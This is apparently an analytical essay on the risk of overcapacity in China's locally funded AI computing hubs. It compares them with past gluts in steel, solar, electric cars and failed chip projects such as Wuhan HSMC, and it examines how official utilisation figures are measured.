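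Guizhou is also one of China's main locations for data centres, and its debts are among the heaviest in the country. In 2024, it ranked 30th among Chinese provinces for its ratio of debt to revenue and 27th for debt to GDP, according to figures from DSET, a Taiwan-based research institute, reported by The Straits Times. Much of the debt paid for roads and bridges, so we can't attribute most of it to data centres. But data centres are part of the same strategy, in which a poor province borrows to build infrastructure and expects industry to follow.

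Guizhou's results so far are mixed. Its economy grew by an average of 7.4 percent a year over the past decade, doubling in size, but its wage growth was the second slowest of any province. DSET concludes that data centres bring heavy spending on land and equipment but do little for local incomes. The comparison covers the whole provincial economy, so it can't isolate the effect of data centres, and wages might have grown even more slowly without them. Residents near Huawei's site described gains including work close to home, a main road and two universities.

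Huawei, Tencent and Apple have data centres in Guizhou, which offers cheap power and a cool climate. Much of the benefit goes to firms and users outside the province, while Guizhou keeps the debt. Andrew Stokols of Singapore Management University said local governments hope data centres will attract other digital industries, but that immediate benefits have been "elusive".

### Ten cities and one market

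Cities can build too much even when their officials are careful. Suppose the market for some computing service can fill five clusters of equal size. If ten cities each expect to win a fifth of this market and each builds one cluster, together they will have built twice what the market needs.

Each city's forecast was reasonable by itself, but the ten forecasts could not all come true. With demand spread evenly, every cluster is half full. At 10 yuan an hour a cluster needs 57 percent utilization to break even, so each of the ten loses about 5 million yuan a year. If only five cities had built, each would have made about 30 million yuan a year.

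A new cluster mainly harms other cities. For example, eight clusters could each be 62.5 percent full and earn 3.8 million yuan. If a ninth opens, all nine fall to 56 percent and each runs a loss of about 1 million yuan. The ninth owner loses only that 1 million, but the other eight are together about 39 million yuan worse off. These figures assume that the price stays at 10 yuan, which is unlikely when every owner has spare hours to sell.

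If demand doubled, all ten clusters would fill up. Cities have good reason to expect growth in AI, and building somewhat early may be sensible. But if each of the ten then plans for a fifth of the larger market, they will build too much again.

Private companies also overbuild, partly because no company can know exactly what its competitors will do. Usually, lenders and shareholders look at the total capacity under construction and become reluctant to fund more. This check is weaker when lenders expect a city to cover the debt.

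### How far cities copy one another

This arithmetic matters only if the ten cities are competing for the same customers. The 1,400 mentions of AI in the 31 provincial outlines are weak evidence that they are. More usefully, People's Daily also reports that 23 provinces plan to strengthen or improve computing infrastructure, 27 plan to build high-quality datasets, and 17 are focusing on AI models and algorithms. Eighteen have made further arrangements for AI Plus in the same six fields as the national programme.

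In July 2026, the Dongguan Municipal Government published a plan for becoming an "AI Plus" city, *东莞市加快建设“人工智能+”城市实施方案（2026—2030年）* (2026), to carry out national and provincial instructions. The plan copies the State Council's 90 percent target for intelligent terminals and AI agents unchanged.

Provinces reply that they have different roles. Anhui, which makes electric vehicles, wants an AI model for cars. Henan will use AI at its tourist attractions, and Ningxia is planning datasets for its wine industry and for translation between Chinese and Arabic. These differences are real, but they are mostly in how provinces will use AI. A server in Henan can do the same work as one in Anhui if both have similar chips. The claim that cities build much the same things is therefore more convincing for data centres than for AI applications.

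Better evidence comes from before the AI boom. Fang and colleagues recorded which of several hundred narrowly defined industries each Chinese city supported each year, and compared these choices with those of provincial and central governments. Cities tended to support the same industries as their province and, to a lesser extent, Beijing. The match was closer in poorer cities and in provinces with more cities, where officials face more competition for promotion. The link between city and central choices was mostly too weak to detect statistically before 2013, but became clearly positive afterwards. Cities within the same province also made increasingly similar choices over time.

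The researchers then ranked cities by when they first supported an industry. Support was associated with more new firms and investment, but the increase in investment was smaller in cities that joined late. Firms in the earliest cities had higher revenue and profits when their industry received support, while in later cities the difference was smaller or negative. Later cities were also less likely to choose industries in which they were already strong, and they relied more on simple tools such as cash subsidies and cheap land than on research grants.

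The researchers suggest overcapacity as one explanation. Another is that cities that started late had less administrative skill, so their policies might have worked badly even with plenty of customers. The researchers call all these results descriptive, because cities don't choose industries at random. An industry may also become less profitable as it matures, which would hurt late arrivals whatever their governments did.

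Luo and colleagues found that about 82 percent of the policies local governments carried out between 2004 and 2020 began locally. Cities whose leaders were competing for the same promotion were 1 to 2 percent less likely to adopt each other's policies, perhaps because an official who copied a rival's idea would strengthen the rival's case for promotion. Much of the growing similarity between cities' policies seems to come from the central government rather than from cities copying each other. A typical central policy reached about 10 city-level governments before 2013 and nearly 30 afterwards.

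Central industrial policies were also 18 to 22 percent less well matched to local supply chains and earlier private investment than local policies were. Stanford SCCEI gives the example of wind farms in provinces with little wind. The finding is a reason to worry about AI Plus, which is a central policy, although neither study covers AI data centres specifically.

The computing projects of 2026 vary widely in scale. Chen reported that Jiashan, a county in Zhejiang province on the border with Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan data centre. This phase has 15,000 petaflops of computing capacity, and the finished centre will have twice that. The first phase has a hundred times the capacity of the centre at Lichuan and almost as much as all of Wuxi, a major industrial city that had 15,619 petaflops of AI computing in June.

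Jiashan has the advantage of being close to Shanghai's customers, so it can serve users who need quick responses. Its operators also hope to attract drug developers and companies that train AI models. Zhejiang is planning its computing network around Hangzhou and Jiaxing, the city that administers Jiashan, according to Zhitongcaijing (2026), a financial news service. The county is therefore following a provincial plan, not just choosing on its own to compete with the big cities. But Shanghai's customers have many other data centres to choose from, and only signed contracts would show that they will choose Jiashan.

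Wuxi's goal is much more modest. According to the Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Wuxi City Focuses on Building an "AI+" Benchmark City* (2026), the city plans to reach 20 EFLOPS by 2030, only about 28 percent more than it has now. It is concentrating more on its AI industry, which it wants to grow to more than 120 billion yuan. Cities clearly have some freedom to decide that they have nearly enough computing, even under the same national plan and similar incentives.

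### Can rivalry find winners?

Defenders of local competition argue that nobody knew in advance which Chinese firms would succeed in new industries, and cities found out by trying. *Why China Succeeds* (2026) presents electric vehicles and batteries as the main example. In 2009, the central government launched a trial programme called "Ten Cities, Thousand Vehicles", and in 2010 it began subsidising private purchases in some cities. Many firms entered, and their competition helped produce a strong industry.

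That account also credits a ruling that protected Chinese makers of one type of battery from foreign patent claims, and a large supply of engineering graduates, so it is hard to know how much rivalry contributed. In *When China's Industrial Policy Works*, Chen and Tang think the Chinese car industry suffered from too little coordination. No agency could make ministries, local governments and carmakers work together on new technology the way the Ministry of Railways did for high-speed trains.

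Hefei, the capital of Anhui, is the usual example of a city that invests well. In 2008, it put billions of yuan into a factory for BOE, a display maker with a record of losses. BOE later became one of the world's largest display makers. The city helped found the chipmakers Nexchip and CXMT in the 2010s. In 2020, investors led by the city put 7 billion yuan into NIO, an electric carmaker that was running out of cash. Hefei used to be a fairly poor inland city and now has substantial display, chip and car industries.

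Hefei's record is impressive, but the city is famous because its investments worked. Judging city investment by Hefei alone is survivorship bias, because it ignores the cities that tried something similar and failed. Nanjing, for instance, supported the electric carmaker Byton, which collapsed before selling cars in volume.

We can't learn much from Hefei's success without knowing how often such investments fail. China has 333 city-level governments. Suppose each one backs three firms, and each firm has a 30 percent chance of success regardless of who chose it. About nine governments would be right all three times by luck, and each would look like an excellent investor. If the chance of success were only 10 percent, we would expect at most one perfect record, and Hefei's success would be much better evidence of skill. Hefei's own record isn't perfect, since the city also backed a maker of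 plasma displays, a technology that lost to liquid crystal.

The results of Fang and colleagues are a better test because they include hundreds of cities that are not usually cited as models. They partly support the defenders, since firms in the cities that moved first tended to gain, but they are less encouraging for a city that copies Hefei after seeing it succeed.

The argument from discovery is also stronger for some parts of a hub than for others. Two cities that back different chip designs or manufacturing methods may learn which one works, and the country can use the better one. Ten cities that fill similar buildings with the same accelerators will learn much less. They may find out which location has the cheapest power or best network connections, but engineers could have estimated most of that before construction.

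## What earlier Chinese overbuilding shows

The fourth premise of the March 2026 warning, that surplus AI and chip capacity will be slow to close or find another use, rests mostly on an analogy with steel, coal, solar panels and cars. Several local chip projects also failed around 2020, including a very large one in Wuhan. Some of these cases resemble an AI hub much more than others.

### Steel and coal

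China's steel glut began with heavy demand. The government's 4 trillion yuan stimulus, which ran from 2008 to 2011, paid for a great deal of construction, which raised demand for steel, according to South China Morning Post's *Why early success of China's supply-side reforms may not last*. The capacity added to meet that demand remained after the spending ended. By the end of 2015, overcapacity had reached 30 percent, according to industry figures in Dialogue Earth, and the larger steelmakers had debt ratios of 70 percent. Coal supply exceeded demand that year by about 420 million tonnes.

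Low prices did not close enough steel mills. In October 2013 the State Council told the steel industry to remove 30 million tonnes of small, inefficient and polluting capacity by the end of 2015. But the Reserve Bank of Australia's *China's Supply-side Structural Reform* (2018) reports that prices, utilisation and profits in several industries kept falling through 2014 and 2015. In January 2016, official guidance called for higher political authority to override the local priorities that kept surplus plants open. The next month the State Council ordered the removal of another 100 to 150 million tonnes of steel capacity.

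Foreign companies doubted that this would work. Joerg Wuttke, president of the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, said in a Reuters report carried by UNIAN, "The system breeds overcapacity."

The cuts were quick once Beijing insisted. In 2016 China removed 65 million tonnes of steel capacity and 290 million tonnes of coal capacity, and 700,000 workers had to move, according to SteelOrbis' *State Council* (2017). S&P Global's *China's quest for balance* reports that China met its target of cutting 150 million tonnes of steel capacity about two years early, and in 2017 China shut unlicensed furnaces with another 140 million tonnes of capacity. Steel companies went from a loss of 84.7 billion yuan in 2015 to an expected profit of 35 billion in 2016, according to official figures in China Daily's *China's steel sector back in the black* (2017).

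The recovery made further closures harder, because mills that had just started to make money again had little reason to close. In November 2016 the Development Research Center of the State Council (2016), a government think tank, listed rising steel and coal prices among the obstacles to cutting capacity.

Ten years later, the steel industry is in trouble again. China made about 725 million tonnes of crude steel in the first nine months of 2026 and used 625 million. The difference of 100 million tonnes, about 14 percent of output, roughly equals its net exports. Members of the China Iron and Steel Association still made a combined profit of 71.8 billion yuan, but their profit from steelmaking fell 75.2 percent, according to the Russian trade publication Metallurgical Bulletin.

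Sputnik's *媒体：中国逾半数大型钢企9月陷入亏损* (2026) reported from the association's figures that about 56 percent of major mills lost money in September. The association had called for production cuts that month, and 44 large companies signed up. Some mills ignored the call and raised output as soon as the market improved slightly. The association accused them of gambling that their rivals would cut instead. Baden-Fuller described the same waiting game in Western industries. Stocks at major mills had reached a three-year high of 16.02 million tonnes, according to Lee's *Chinese steel cuts raise hopes for Korean steelmakers* (2026).

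Other countries besides China also have too much steel capacity. The OECD's steel committee expects the worldwide excess to pass 700 million tonnes by the end of 2026 if current trends continue (Silva, 2026, *Global steel excess capacity could exceed 700 million tonnes*).

### Solar panels

Solar power is a closer match for AI than steel because it is a new technology whose use the government wants to expand. China's installed solar capacity reached 1.27 billion kilowatts in June 2026, up 15.8 percent in a year, according to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026). Even so, solar manufacturers used only about 40 to 60 percent of their production capacity in July. The price of polysilicon, the purified silicon in most panels, had fallen more than 40 percent since January and was below the average cost of making it.

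*Over 90% of China's solar supply chain is reporting losses, says IEA* (2026) cites International Energy Agency findings that more than 90 percent of China's major solar manufacturers reported net losses. Six of the largest lost a combined 25 billion yuan or so in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's calculation in *Chinese PV Firms Show Signs of Improvement Despite USD3.7 Billion in Net Losses* (2026). One of the six, TCL Zhonghuan, said the prices of its main products were close to cash costs. Prices tend to fall to about that level in a long glut.

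Daqo New Energy, a polysilicon maker, shows how long a company can keep producing at a loss. It lost about 2 billion yuan in those nine months while raising output by 72.5 percent, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai. It could afford to continue because it had more than 11 billion yuan in cash and similar assets and very little debt. Polysilicon makers had about 522,000 tonnes in stock at the end of July, more than four months of production at September's rate.

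China's solar industry has struggled to relieve its overcapacity through exports. The country added 72 gigawatts of solar power in the first half of 2026, compared with 212 gigawatts a year earlier, when developers were hurrying to finish projects before a change in electricity pricing. In April the government ended a tax rebate on solar exports, and July's exports were 21.4 percent lower than a year before, according to Slav (2026), in *China's Solar Boom Hits A Wall As Industry Losses Mount*. SMM's *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026) found that foreign buyers could still bargain hard in the third quarter.

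By November 2026 the industry showed some signs of improvement. Five of the six large companies lost less in the third quarter than in the second, but the sixth, Trina Solar, went from a small profit to a loss of 1.7 billion yuan. Daqo's loss also shrank, partly because it wrote down its inventory by less, which is weaker evidence of recovery than higher prices would be. Eight polysilicon makers met in Hangzhou in October to discuss cutting output and stopping sales below cost, according to *Chinese polysilicon producers weigh price floor, output cuts amid oversupply* (2026). Regulators hope that new mandatory standards, which take effect in January 2027, will push out inefficient producers. By then the slump will have lasted about three years, judging by Caixin's account.

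### Electric vehicles

Chinese companies have 61 percent of the world market for new energy vehicles, which include battery cars and plug-in hybrids, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *Price wars and survival*. They are also in a long price war at home. The Chinese car industry as a whole earned a margin of 3.3 percent on sales in the first nine months of 2026, and its profit fell 23 percent. In September the margin was 1.4 percent, the lowest for any month on record, according to Yicai Global's *Profits Still Under Pressure in China's Auto Industry Amid Price Wars* (2026).

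These margins are thin but positive, so the car industry is a weaker example of overcapacity than solar, where nearly every company is losing money. However, the average can be positive even if weaker companies are losing heavily, and it includes any help from local governments.

It is unclear whether the carmakers' price war is ending. Shu's *China's auto supply chain shifts from price wars to value competition* (2026) reports that regulators have been restraining price cuts and that the war is cooling. But Gasgoo's *November Auto Market Retail Sales Fall 25%, Tesla First to Extend Incentives* (2026) reports that retail sales were down 25 percent in November and that Tesla extended its buyer incentives to the end of December. Even if carmakers stop cutting prices, they will have to spread the cost of their factories over fewer sales.

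*China's EV boom enters a phase of overcapacity cleanup* (Yu, 2026) reports that China's EV industry has begun clearing its overcapacity, but Industriemagazin's *BYD, Nio und Geely* argues that political interests are slowing the process. Beijing is also still promoting the industry. In September 2026 it issued a new five-year plan for internet-connected electric cars (China Daily, *5-year plan to rev up NEV sector*, 2026). A city can use that plan to justify keeping a struggling car plant open.

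### Wuhan Hongxin and the failed chip projects

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. (HSMC) was meant to be one of China's most advanced chipmakers, but it never made a chip. The government of Dongxihu, a district of Wuhan, set it up in November 2017 with a Beijing company that was four days old. The Beijing company promised 1.8 billion yuan for 90 percent of the shares, and the district put in 200 million for the other 10 percent. Gan reports in *Out of bargaining chips* that the 1.8 billion never arrived.

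The man behind the Beijing company called himself Cao Shan and carried business cards that described him as a vice president of TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. His real name was Bao Enbao, and he had only a primary school education. These details come from an investigation by the Chinese news site 36Kr. Gan's article draws on that investigation and *Billion Dollar Heist* (Boyd, 2021) translates it, so the two accounts are not independent.

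The plan called for 128 billion yuan in two stages, 52 billion and then 76 billion, according to Caixin Global's *Four Things to Know About China's $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021). The plant would make 30,000 wafers a month with a 14-nanometre process and later move to 7 nanometres. South China Morning Post's *China's semiconductors* (2021) reported that local authorities expected 50,000 jobs and 60 billion yuan of output a year. When an employee asked why the company did not start with something easier, Bao answered that a 65-nanometre project would be worth 8 billion yuan and a 14-nanometre one 120 billion.

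A rival district across the Yangtze had backed Yangtze Memory, which was becoming a serious maker of memory chips, and Dongxihu wanted a similar success. Bao had already sought support in Guangzhou, Hefei, Chengdu and Nanjing and failed to get it.

Competition between cities can therefore help a bad project as well as a good one. Suppose each city has a 90 percent chance of rejecting a project like HSMC. A promoter who visits ten cities has a 65 percent chance of finding one that accepts, and one who visits twenty has an 88 percent chance. The city that accepts is also likely to have poor checks. Hefei's refusal is a small piece of evidence that its good record as an investor is not all luck.

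In January and March 2019 the district put in another 8 billion yuan. That summer HSMC hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, as chief executive. Because of Chiang's reputation, experienced engineers joined HSMC and the Dutch company ASML agreed to sell it a lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto wafers. Meanwhile, a contractor with no experience of chip plants was building the plant from another chipmaker's old drawings. Workers had to raise the ceiling because it was too low for the lithography machine.

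Contractors were already complaining about unpaid bills, and in late 2019 a court froze HSMC's use of the land for its second stage. The company held a ceremony for the new machine in December. On 20 January 2020 it mortgaged the machine, still unused, to a local bank for 580 million yuan. Two days later, construction workers stormed the district government's offices to demand 50 million yuan in unpaid wages.

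Chiang resigned in June. In July, the local government reported that 112.3 billion of the planned 128 billion yuan had never arrived, according to Caixin Global's *Wuhan Gives Up on Troubled $18.5 Billion Chipmaking Project* (2021). That implies HSMC had received about 15.7 billion. 36Kr estimated that 12.4 billion yuan should still have been in its accounts, but the company had little more than 10 million. Some of the money had gone to firms connected with its managers, including a training company run by the chairwoman's brother.

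A district-owned company took full control of HSMC in November 2020 but failed to find new investors, and in February 2021 HSMC told its remaining staff to resign. When the South China Morning Post visited the following month, the site had unfinished buildings with exposed steel bars, and the only people there were former employees asking for compensation.

HSMC is a famous warning about local chip projects, but it never began production, so it is not an example of overcapacity. It better supports the warning's first premise, because Dongxihu invested billions of yuan in a plant with no customers and apparently did not check whether the majority owner had paid or even who he was. Most AI hubs are not frauds, but a city that failed to notice these problems could also fail to notice that an honest operator's sales forecast is too optimistic.

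More than ten prominent chip projects with government backing failed in about two years, according to the South China Morning Post. They included a $3 billion project in Nanjing that could not attract investors and a GlobalFoundries plant in Chengdu that stood idle for almost two years before it closed. The Chinese chipmaker Huahong later took over the Chengdu project and started a new plant next door, according to Yicai Global's *BYD, Huahong Take On Abandoned Semiconductor Fab Projects in China's Chengdu*. BYD took over a different abandoned chip site in the same city. HSMC's engineers also found new jobs quickly. These outcomes are evidence against the fourth premise, at least for projects that fail early. A half-built plant has little equipment to write off, and other companies may want its land and staff.

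### What closes surplus capacity

These industries got into difficulty in similar ways. Beijing signaled that it wanted more of a product, local governments rushed to support it, and producers cut prices once they had built more than customers would buy. Companies then looked for customers abroad and put off closing. The failed chip projects never got as far as cutting prices because they had nothing to sell.

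Capacity seems to close mainly when its owner runs out of money or when Beijing orders it to close. HSMC stopped because it ran out of money. Steel mills closed in large numbers after 2016 because the central government forced local governments to cooperate. Daqo kept expanding through years of low prices because it had plenty of cash.

The fourth premise is therefore well supported, but surplus capacity lasts only as long as someone is willing to cover its losses. Cities can cover a data centre's losses with electricity subsidies and extended loans, which are much less visible than a steelworks.

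Exports can also keep surplus capacity open. Selling abroad lets a steel mill put off deciding whether to close, but it also takes business from foreign mills, whose governments may respond. South Korea is considering another five years of anti-dumping duties on some Chinese steel beams. Chinese solar companies are finding that export markets shrink as more countries put up barriers.

### How AI computing and chips differ

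| Industry | Demand in China in 2026 | Outlet for a surplus | What removes capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | Falling | Exports | Central orders, bankruptcy |
| Solar panels | Installations down sharply | Exports | Bankruptcy, new standards |
| Cars | Retail sales down in autumn | Exports | Bankruptcy, mergers |
| AI computing | Rising | Mostly other users in China | Ageing of the chips |
| Advanced chips | Rising | Limited, as China needs them itself | Newer processes |

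Rising demand is the most obvious difference from steel. A growing market can fill data centres that opened too early, while Chinese steel consumption is still falling. But growing demand did not prevent overcapacity in the solar industry, which expanded even faster than its market.

**AI hardware ages quickly**, so its owner cannot gain much by waiting for prices to recover. The hypothetical cluster of 1,000 accelerators has fixed costs of 40 million yuan a year. If a glut kept the price at 3 yuan an hour for three years, about as long as the solar slump, the owner would lose about 94 million yuan even if every accelerator were busy all the time. If the price then returned to 10 yuan, the accelerators would make a profit of only 60 million yuan in their two remaining years, leaving the owner 34 million yuan worse off. A plant with the same yearly figures and a twenty-year life would end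 up about 418 million yuan better off, because it would have seventeen profitable years.

A steelmaker that survives a slump may do well afterwards, but the owner of an AI data centre will probably have to buy new chips before it can benefit from a recovery. That gives its lenders and its city a chance to stop supporting it. The fourth premise is therefore weaker for AI computing than for steel, although a city that replaces its chips to meet a new target could prolong a surplus for a long time.

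**Export controls** limit how many advanced chips China can make. A city with enough money can usually buy a blast furnace or a solar production line, but it may not be able to buy the best chipmaking equipment. An affiliate of Hua Hong, one of China's largest chipmakers, had planned to develop 14-nanometre chips but would not go ahead because of the risk and the lack of tools, an analyst said in the South China Morning Post's *Hua Hong Semiconductor gets state backing for US$6.7 billion wafer fab*. These limits make a glut of advanced chips much less likely, but they push investment towards mature chips, for which Chinese companies can buy most of what they need. Beijing may want some spare capacity in strategic goods like chips anyway.

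Under export controls, a city that cannot get the best accelerators for its data centres may buy weaker ones to meet its goals, and customers may not want them. Something like this seems to have happened with some of the data centres that stood idle between 2023 and 2025.

**Idle computing is hard to export.** A steel mill can ship its surplus abroad, but a foreign customer of a Chinese data centre would have to send its data to China and accept the delay, the legal risks and possibly unfamiliar chips. Chinese AI companies can export computing indirectly by selling foreign users access to models that run on machines in China. But those companies will choose the best machines they can get, so this may bring little business to a half-empty data centre in a small city. A surplus of AI computing would therefore probably cause fewer trade disputes than surplus steel, and prices in China would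 have to fall further to clear it.

### The benefits of a glut and who paid for them

Some people think this kind of waste is worthwhile. China's years of overbuilding in solar and electric cars also produced some of the world's leading companies and very cheap products. Xu Mengnan, an investment manager, told the South China Morning Post in 2021 that chips were following the same path and that the bad projects would fail and leave the good ones.

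In 2006, three levels of government raised about 10 billion yuan for Wuhan Xinxin, a chip plant, according to Huxiu's *长江存储IPO创纪录，武汉憋了二十年的大招* (2026). The plant started production in September 2008, as the financial crisis began, and its main customer sought bankruptcy protection the next year. It lost money for ten years, but the city refused to sell it. In 2016 it became the foundation for Yangtze Memory, which by the second quarter of 2026 was the world's third-largest supplier of flash memory, with 14 percent of shipments. Yangtze Memory now plans to raise 33 billion yuan on the stock market.

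Wuhan Xinxin would have failed a strict test of overcapacity around 2012, but closing it would probably have been a mistake. Nobody could have known that at the time, and the same patience kept many steel mills open that never recovered. Yangtze Memory became a very good chipmaker, but its success also helped persuade Dongxihu, a district in the same city, to back HSMC, which was a very expensive failure.

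Buyers gained the most from overbuilding. Chinese households got cheaper cars, and people around the world got cheaper solar panels, partly at the expense of Chinese taxpayers and investors. The harm was spread across many groups. In July 2026 alone, the shares of 144 Chinese solar companies fell by an average of 20.5 percent. Five of the six large solar companies that Yicai Global examined have liabilities worth more than 75 percent of their assets, so their lenders are also at risk. The 2016 steel and coal cuts disrupted the lives of 700,000 workers. At HSMC, hundreds of construction workers never recovered their wages for the year, and the district lost most of the money it had invested.

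Supporters of overbuilding need to show that AI hubs would produce similar benefits. Solar companies learned to make panels more cheaply by making a lot of them. Data centre operators buy their chips, so much of this learning happens at the chipmaker. Orders from local data centres may help Huawei and other Chinese companies improve their chips, and surplus capacity would give AI developers cheap computing. Both would benefit China, but a small city that pays for a data centre will gain little unless the chipmakers or AI developers are also based there.

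## Idle and scarce AI computing at the same time

China's first rush to build AI data centres ran from 2023 to 2025, and many of the new centres stood empty. Local governments and private investors announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, from Inner Mongolia to Guangdong, and at least 150 were complete by the end of 2024, according to TechSpot. A common plan was to buy AI accelerators and rent them to companies that wanted to train their own models. By early 2025 owners were trying to sell accelerators they could not rent out, but an industry source told MIT Technology Review that there weren't many buyers.

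By the second half of 2026, Chinese AI companies were short of computing power, while some of the country's data centres were still partly idle.

### Where the figures for idle capacity come from

The best-known figure from the first rush is that up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing resources were unused. AIwire (2025) took it from Caiwei Chen's March 2025 investigation in MIT Technology Review, which had taken it from Chinese news outlets. English-language reports of a glut go back at least to September 2024, when Light Reading's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) described a huge amount of excess capacity, also based on Chinese media investigations. China was planning 50 AI computing centres by 2025, but by one estimate 70 were already under way.

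Articles that repeat one another are not independent evidence. "Up to 80 percent" is also a maximum for new facilities, not a national average. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* gives another common figure, a utilisation rate of 20 to 30 percent, as a low point for some data centres in western China, so that figure is not a national average either.

Official research supports the general picture but includes no figure. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, wrote that the load on AI computing facilities varied widely and that centres built by local governments and state-owned platforms, in particular, needed to become more useful. CAICT answers to the ministry, so it has little reason to exaggerate this problem. Its finding is also some of the best evidence that supply-driven expansion produced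 worse data centres than commercial building did.

### Why the first centres stood empty

Light Reading blamed the builders for overestimating demand and lacking the skills for complex AI work. An AI cluster is much harder to run than a room of web servers, because thousands of accelerators may have to work on one job for weeks, and a single failure can interrupt all of them.

Many centres were also too small for the customers they hoped to attract. When a company trains a large model, each accelerator does part of the calculation and exchanges results with the others after every step. The accelerators therefore need very fast connections and usually have to be in one place, so ten counties with 1,000 accelerators each can't offer the same service as one site with 10,000. CAICT estimates that training a large general model from scratch takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end accelerators,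 and that a centre with around 100 petaflops can train or adjust a small model, or run a finished one.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that took relatively little computing to train. AIwire suggested that this efficiency had undercut demand for large data centres. DeepSeek also let anyone download the model, so companies could run it without paying to train their own. Owners who had planned to rent out accelerators for training lost potential customers.

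Efficient models have not reduced the overall need for computing. Each answer may need less computing than before, but people and software request far more answers. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, reported in July that rapidly growing use of AI models and agents was causing shortages of advanced computing.

The shift from training to running models should have helped small centres, since running a model needs fewer accelerators. The 150-petaflops centre at Lichuan seems to have benefited. Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026) put its utilisation above 80 percent. Lichuan has cheap hydropower and a cool climate, and a satellite company built a ground station beside the centre to process its data there. The centre also serves the local government and has used spare capacity to develop a tourism model.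 Lichuan is a good counterexample to the claim that remote centres can't attract users, but it is weaker evidence of viable demand, because the income from some of that work may not cover the full cost of the machines.

### How much computing China has now

China's intelligent computing capacity has grown quickly since then. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the National Data Administration's figure for the end of 2025. MIIT later reported 1,882 EFLOPS (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026), 2,185 EFLOPS (Zhou and Tang, *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*, 2026), and 2,592 EFLOPS (Zhou and Zhao, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, 2026).

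| End of | Intelligent computing capacity (EFLOPS) | Added in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1,590 | |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 292 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 303 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 407 |

Building sped up between June and September, but the yearly growth rate fell from 177 percent to 146 percent because the total a year earlier was larger. On 24 November, the September total was still MIIT's latest, according to Yicai's *工信部：截至9月底，我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS，同比增长146%* (2026).

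These totals use 16-bit arithmetic, so 2,592 EFLOPS is equivalent to about 2.6 million Nvidia H100s. The Strategist gives 268 EFLOPS for the whole country in 2024, but officials used to count in 32-bit arithmetic, so comparing the two figures directly would greatly overstate the growth.

MIIT's plan for the communications industry, published in September 2026, targets 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Reaching it would take average growth of about 37 percent a year from the September total, or roughly 424 EFLOPS a quarter. China added almost that much in the third quarter, so it could hit the target without building much faster than it does now.

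### What the official utilisation rate measures

In July, MIIT also released a figure of 71.4 percent for computing facilities nationwide, which Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) called an "overall utilization rate." Zhou and Tang reported the Chinese term as *shangjialü* (上架率), literally the rate at which things are on the rack, so this seemingly healthy figure may not answer the reports of idle data centres.

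An official glossary on the Beijing city government's website defines the rate as the number of racks (the metal cabinets that hold servers) actually in use divided by the total number of racks. The rate measures how much of a data centre's space has equipment in it, so a rack can apparently count as in use even if nobody has rented its servers or the rented servers sit idle all day.

English translations have made this harder to see. The English version of MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) translates the same term as "availability rate". A 2024 action plan for greener data centres set a goal of an overall racking rate of at least 60 percent, which Sixth Tone described as a national goal of getting at least 60 percent of data centres online by the end of 2025. China has comfortably passed the racking-rate goal, but this is weak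 evidence of how many customers the data centres have.

China's scoring system for national green data centres treats rack use and computing load separately, awarding up to four points out of 100 for the first and up to three for the second. MIIT did not release a national figure for computing load with the 71.4 percent rate for rack use, and Zhou and Zhao's report of its October briefing includes no newer figure for either.

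The 71.4 percent also covers computing facilities in general, both AI accelerators and ordinary servers, so the rate for AI data centres could be well above or below it. MIIT's survey of data centres for 2023 may indicate which facilities the rate counts. For that survey, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2024) asked for information on sites with more than 100 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each, a threshold low enough to include many small server rooms. The 2026 rate may not cover the same sites.

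A city can raise its racking rate by installing servers, even without a customer for them. Under MIIT's 2023 plan, officials were to scrutinise proposals for new data centres more closely in areas where the rate was below 50 percent, so filling empty racks can improve a city's case for building more data centres.

### Three rates for one data centre

Zheng Zheng, deputy general manager of a Shanghai network company, proposed better measures at an industry conference in November 2026. According to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, Zheng wants operators to report how much capacity they have racked, how much they have allocated to customers, and how much is effectively in use.

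For example, suppose the hypothetical cluster of 1,000 accelerators is in a hall with space for 1,250. Customers rent 600 of the accelerators. On average, 240 of those are doing productive work at any moment, while the other 360 wait for data, sit between jobs or run programs that have failed.

| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | 1,000 accelerators in 1,250 places | 80% |
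| Allocated | 600 rented out of 1,000 installed | 60% |
| Effectively used | 240 working out of 1,000 installed | 24% |

All three rates are correct. A city official would probably quote the 80 percent, and a journalist looking for waste would quote the 24 percent. The operator can also change the denominator. Dividing the 240 working accelerators by the 600 rented ones raises the effective use rate to 40 percent, even though no more accelerators are working.

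For overcapacity, the allocated rate matters more than effective use, which Zheng considers the most important measure because it shows how much work the machines do. Customers pay for all the accelerators they rent, including those they leave idle. At 10 yuan an hour, this cluster needs to sell 57 percent of its hours to break even. With 60 percent rented, it would make a profit of about 2 million yuan a year, even though three quarters of its accelerators are doing nothing useful. That profit might not last, because customers who get so little from their accelerators may rent fewer next year.

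"Effectively used" also needs a more exact definition. It could mean the share of time an accelerator is busy, or the share of its rated speed that it reaches. Even a well-run training job often reaches less than half the rated speed, because accelerators spend time moving data. An operator who measures speed will report a much lower rate than one who measures busy hours.

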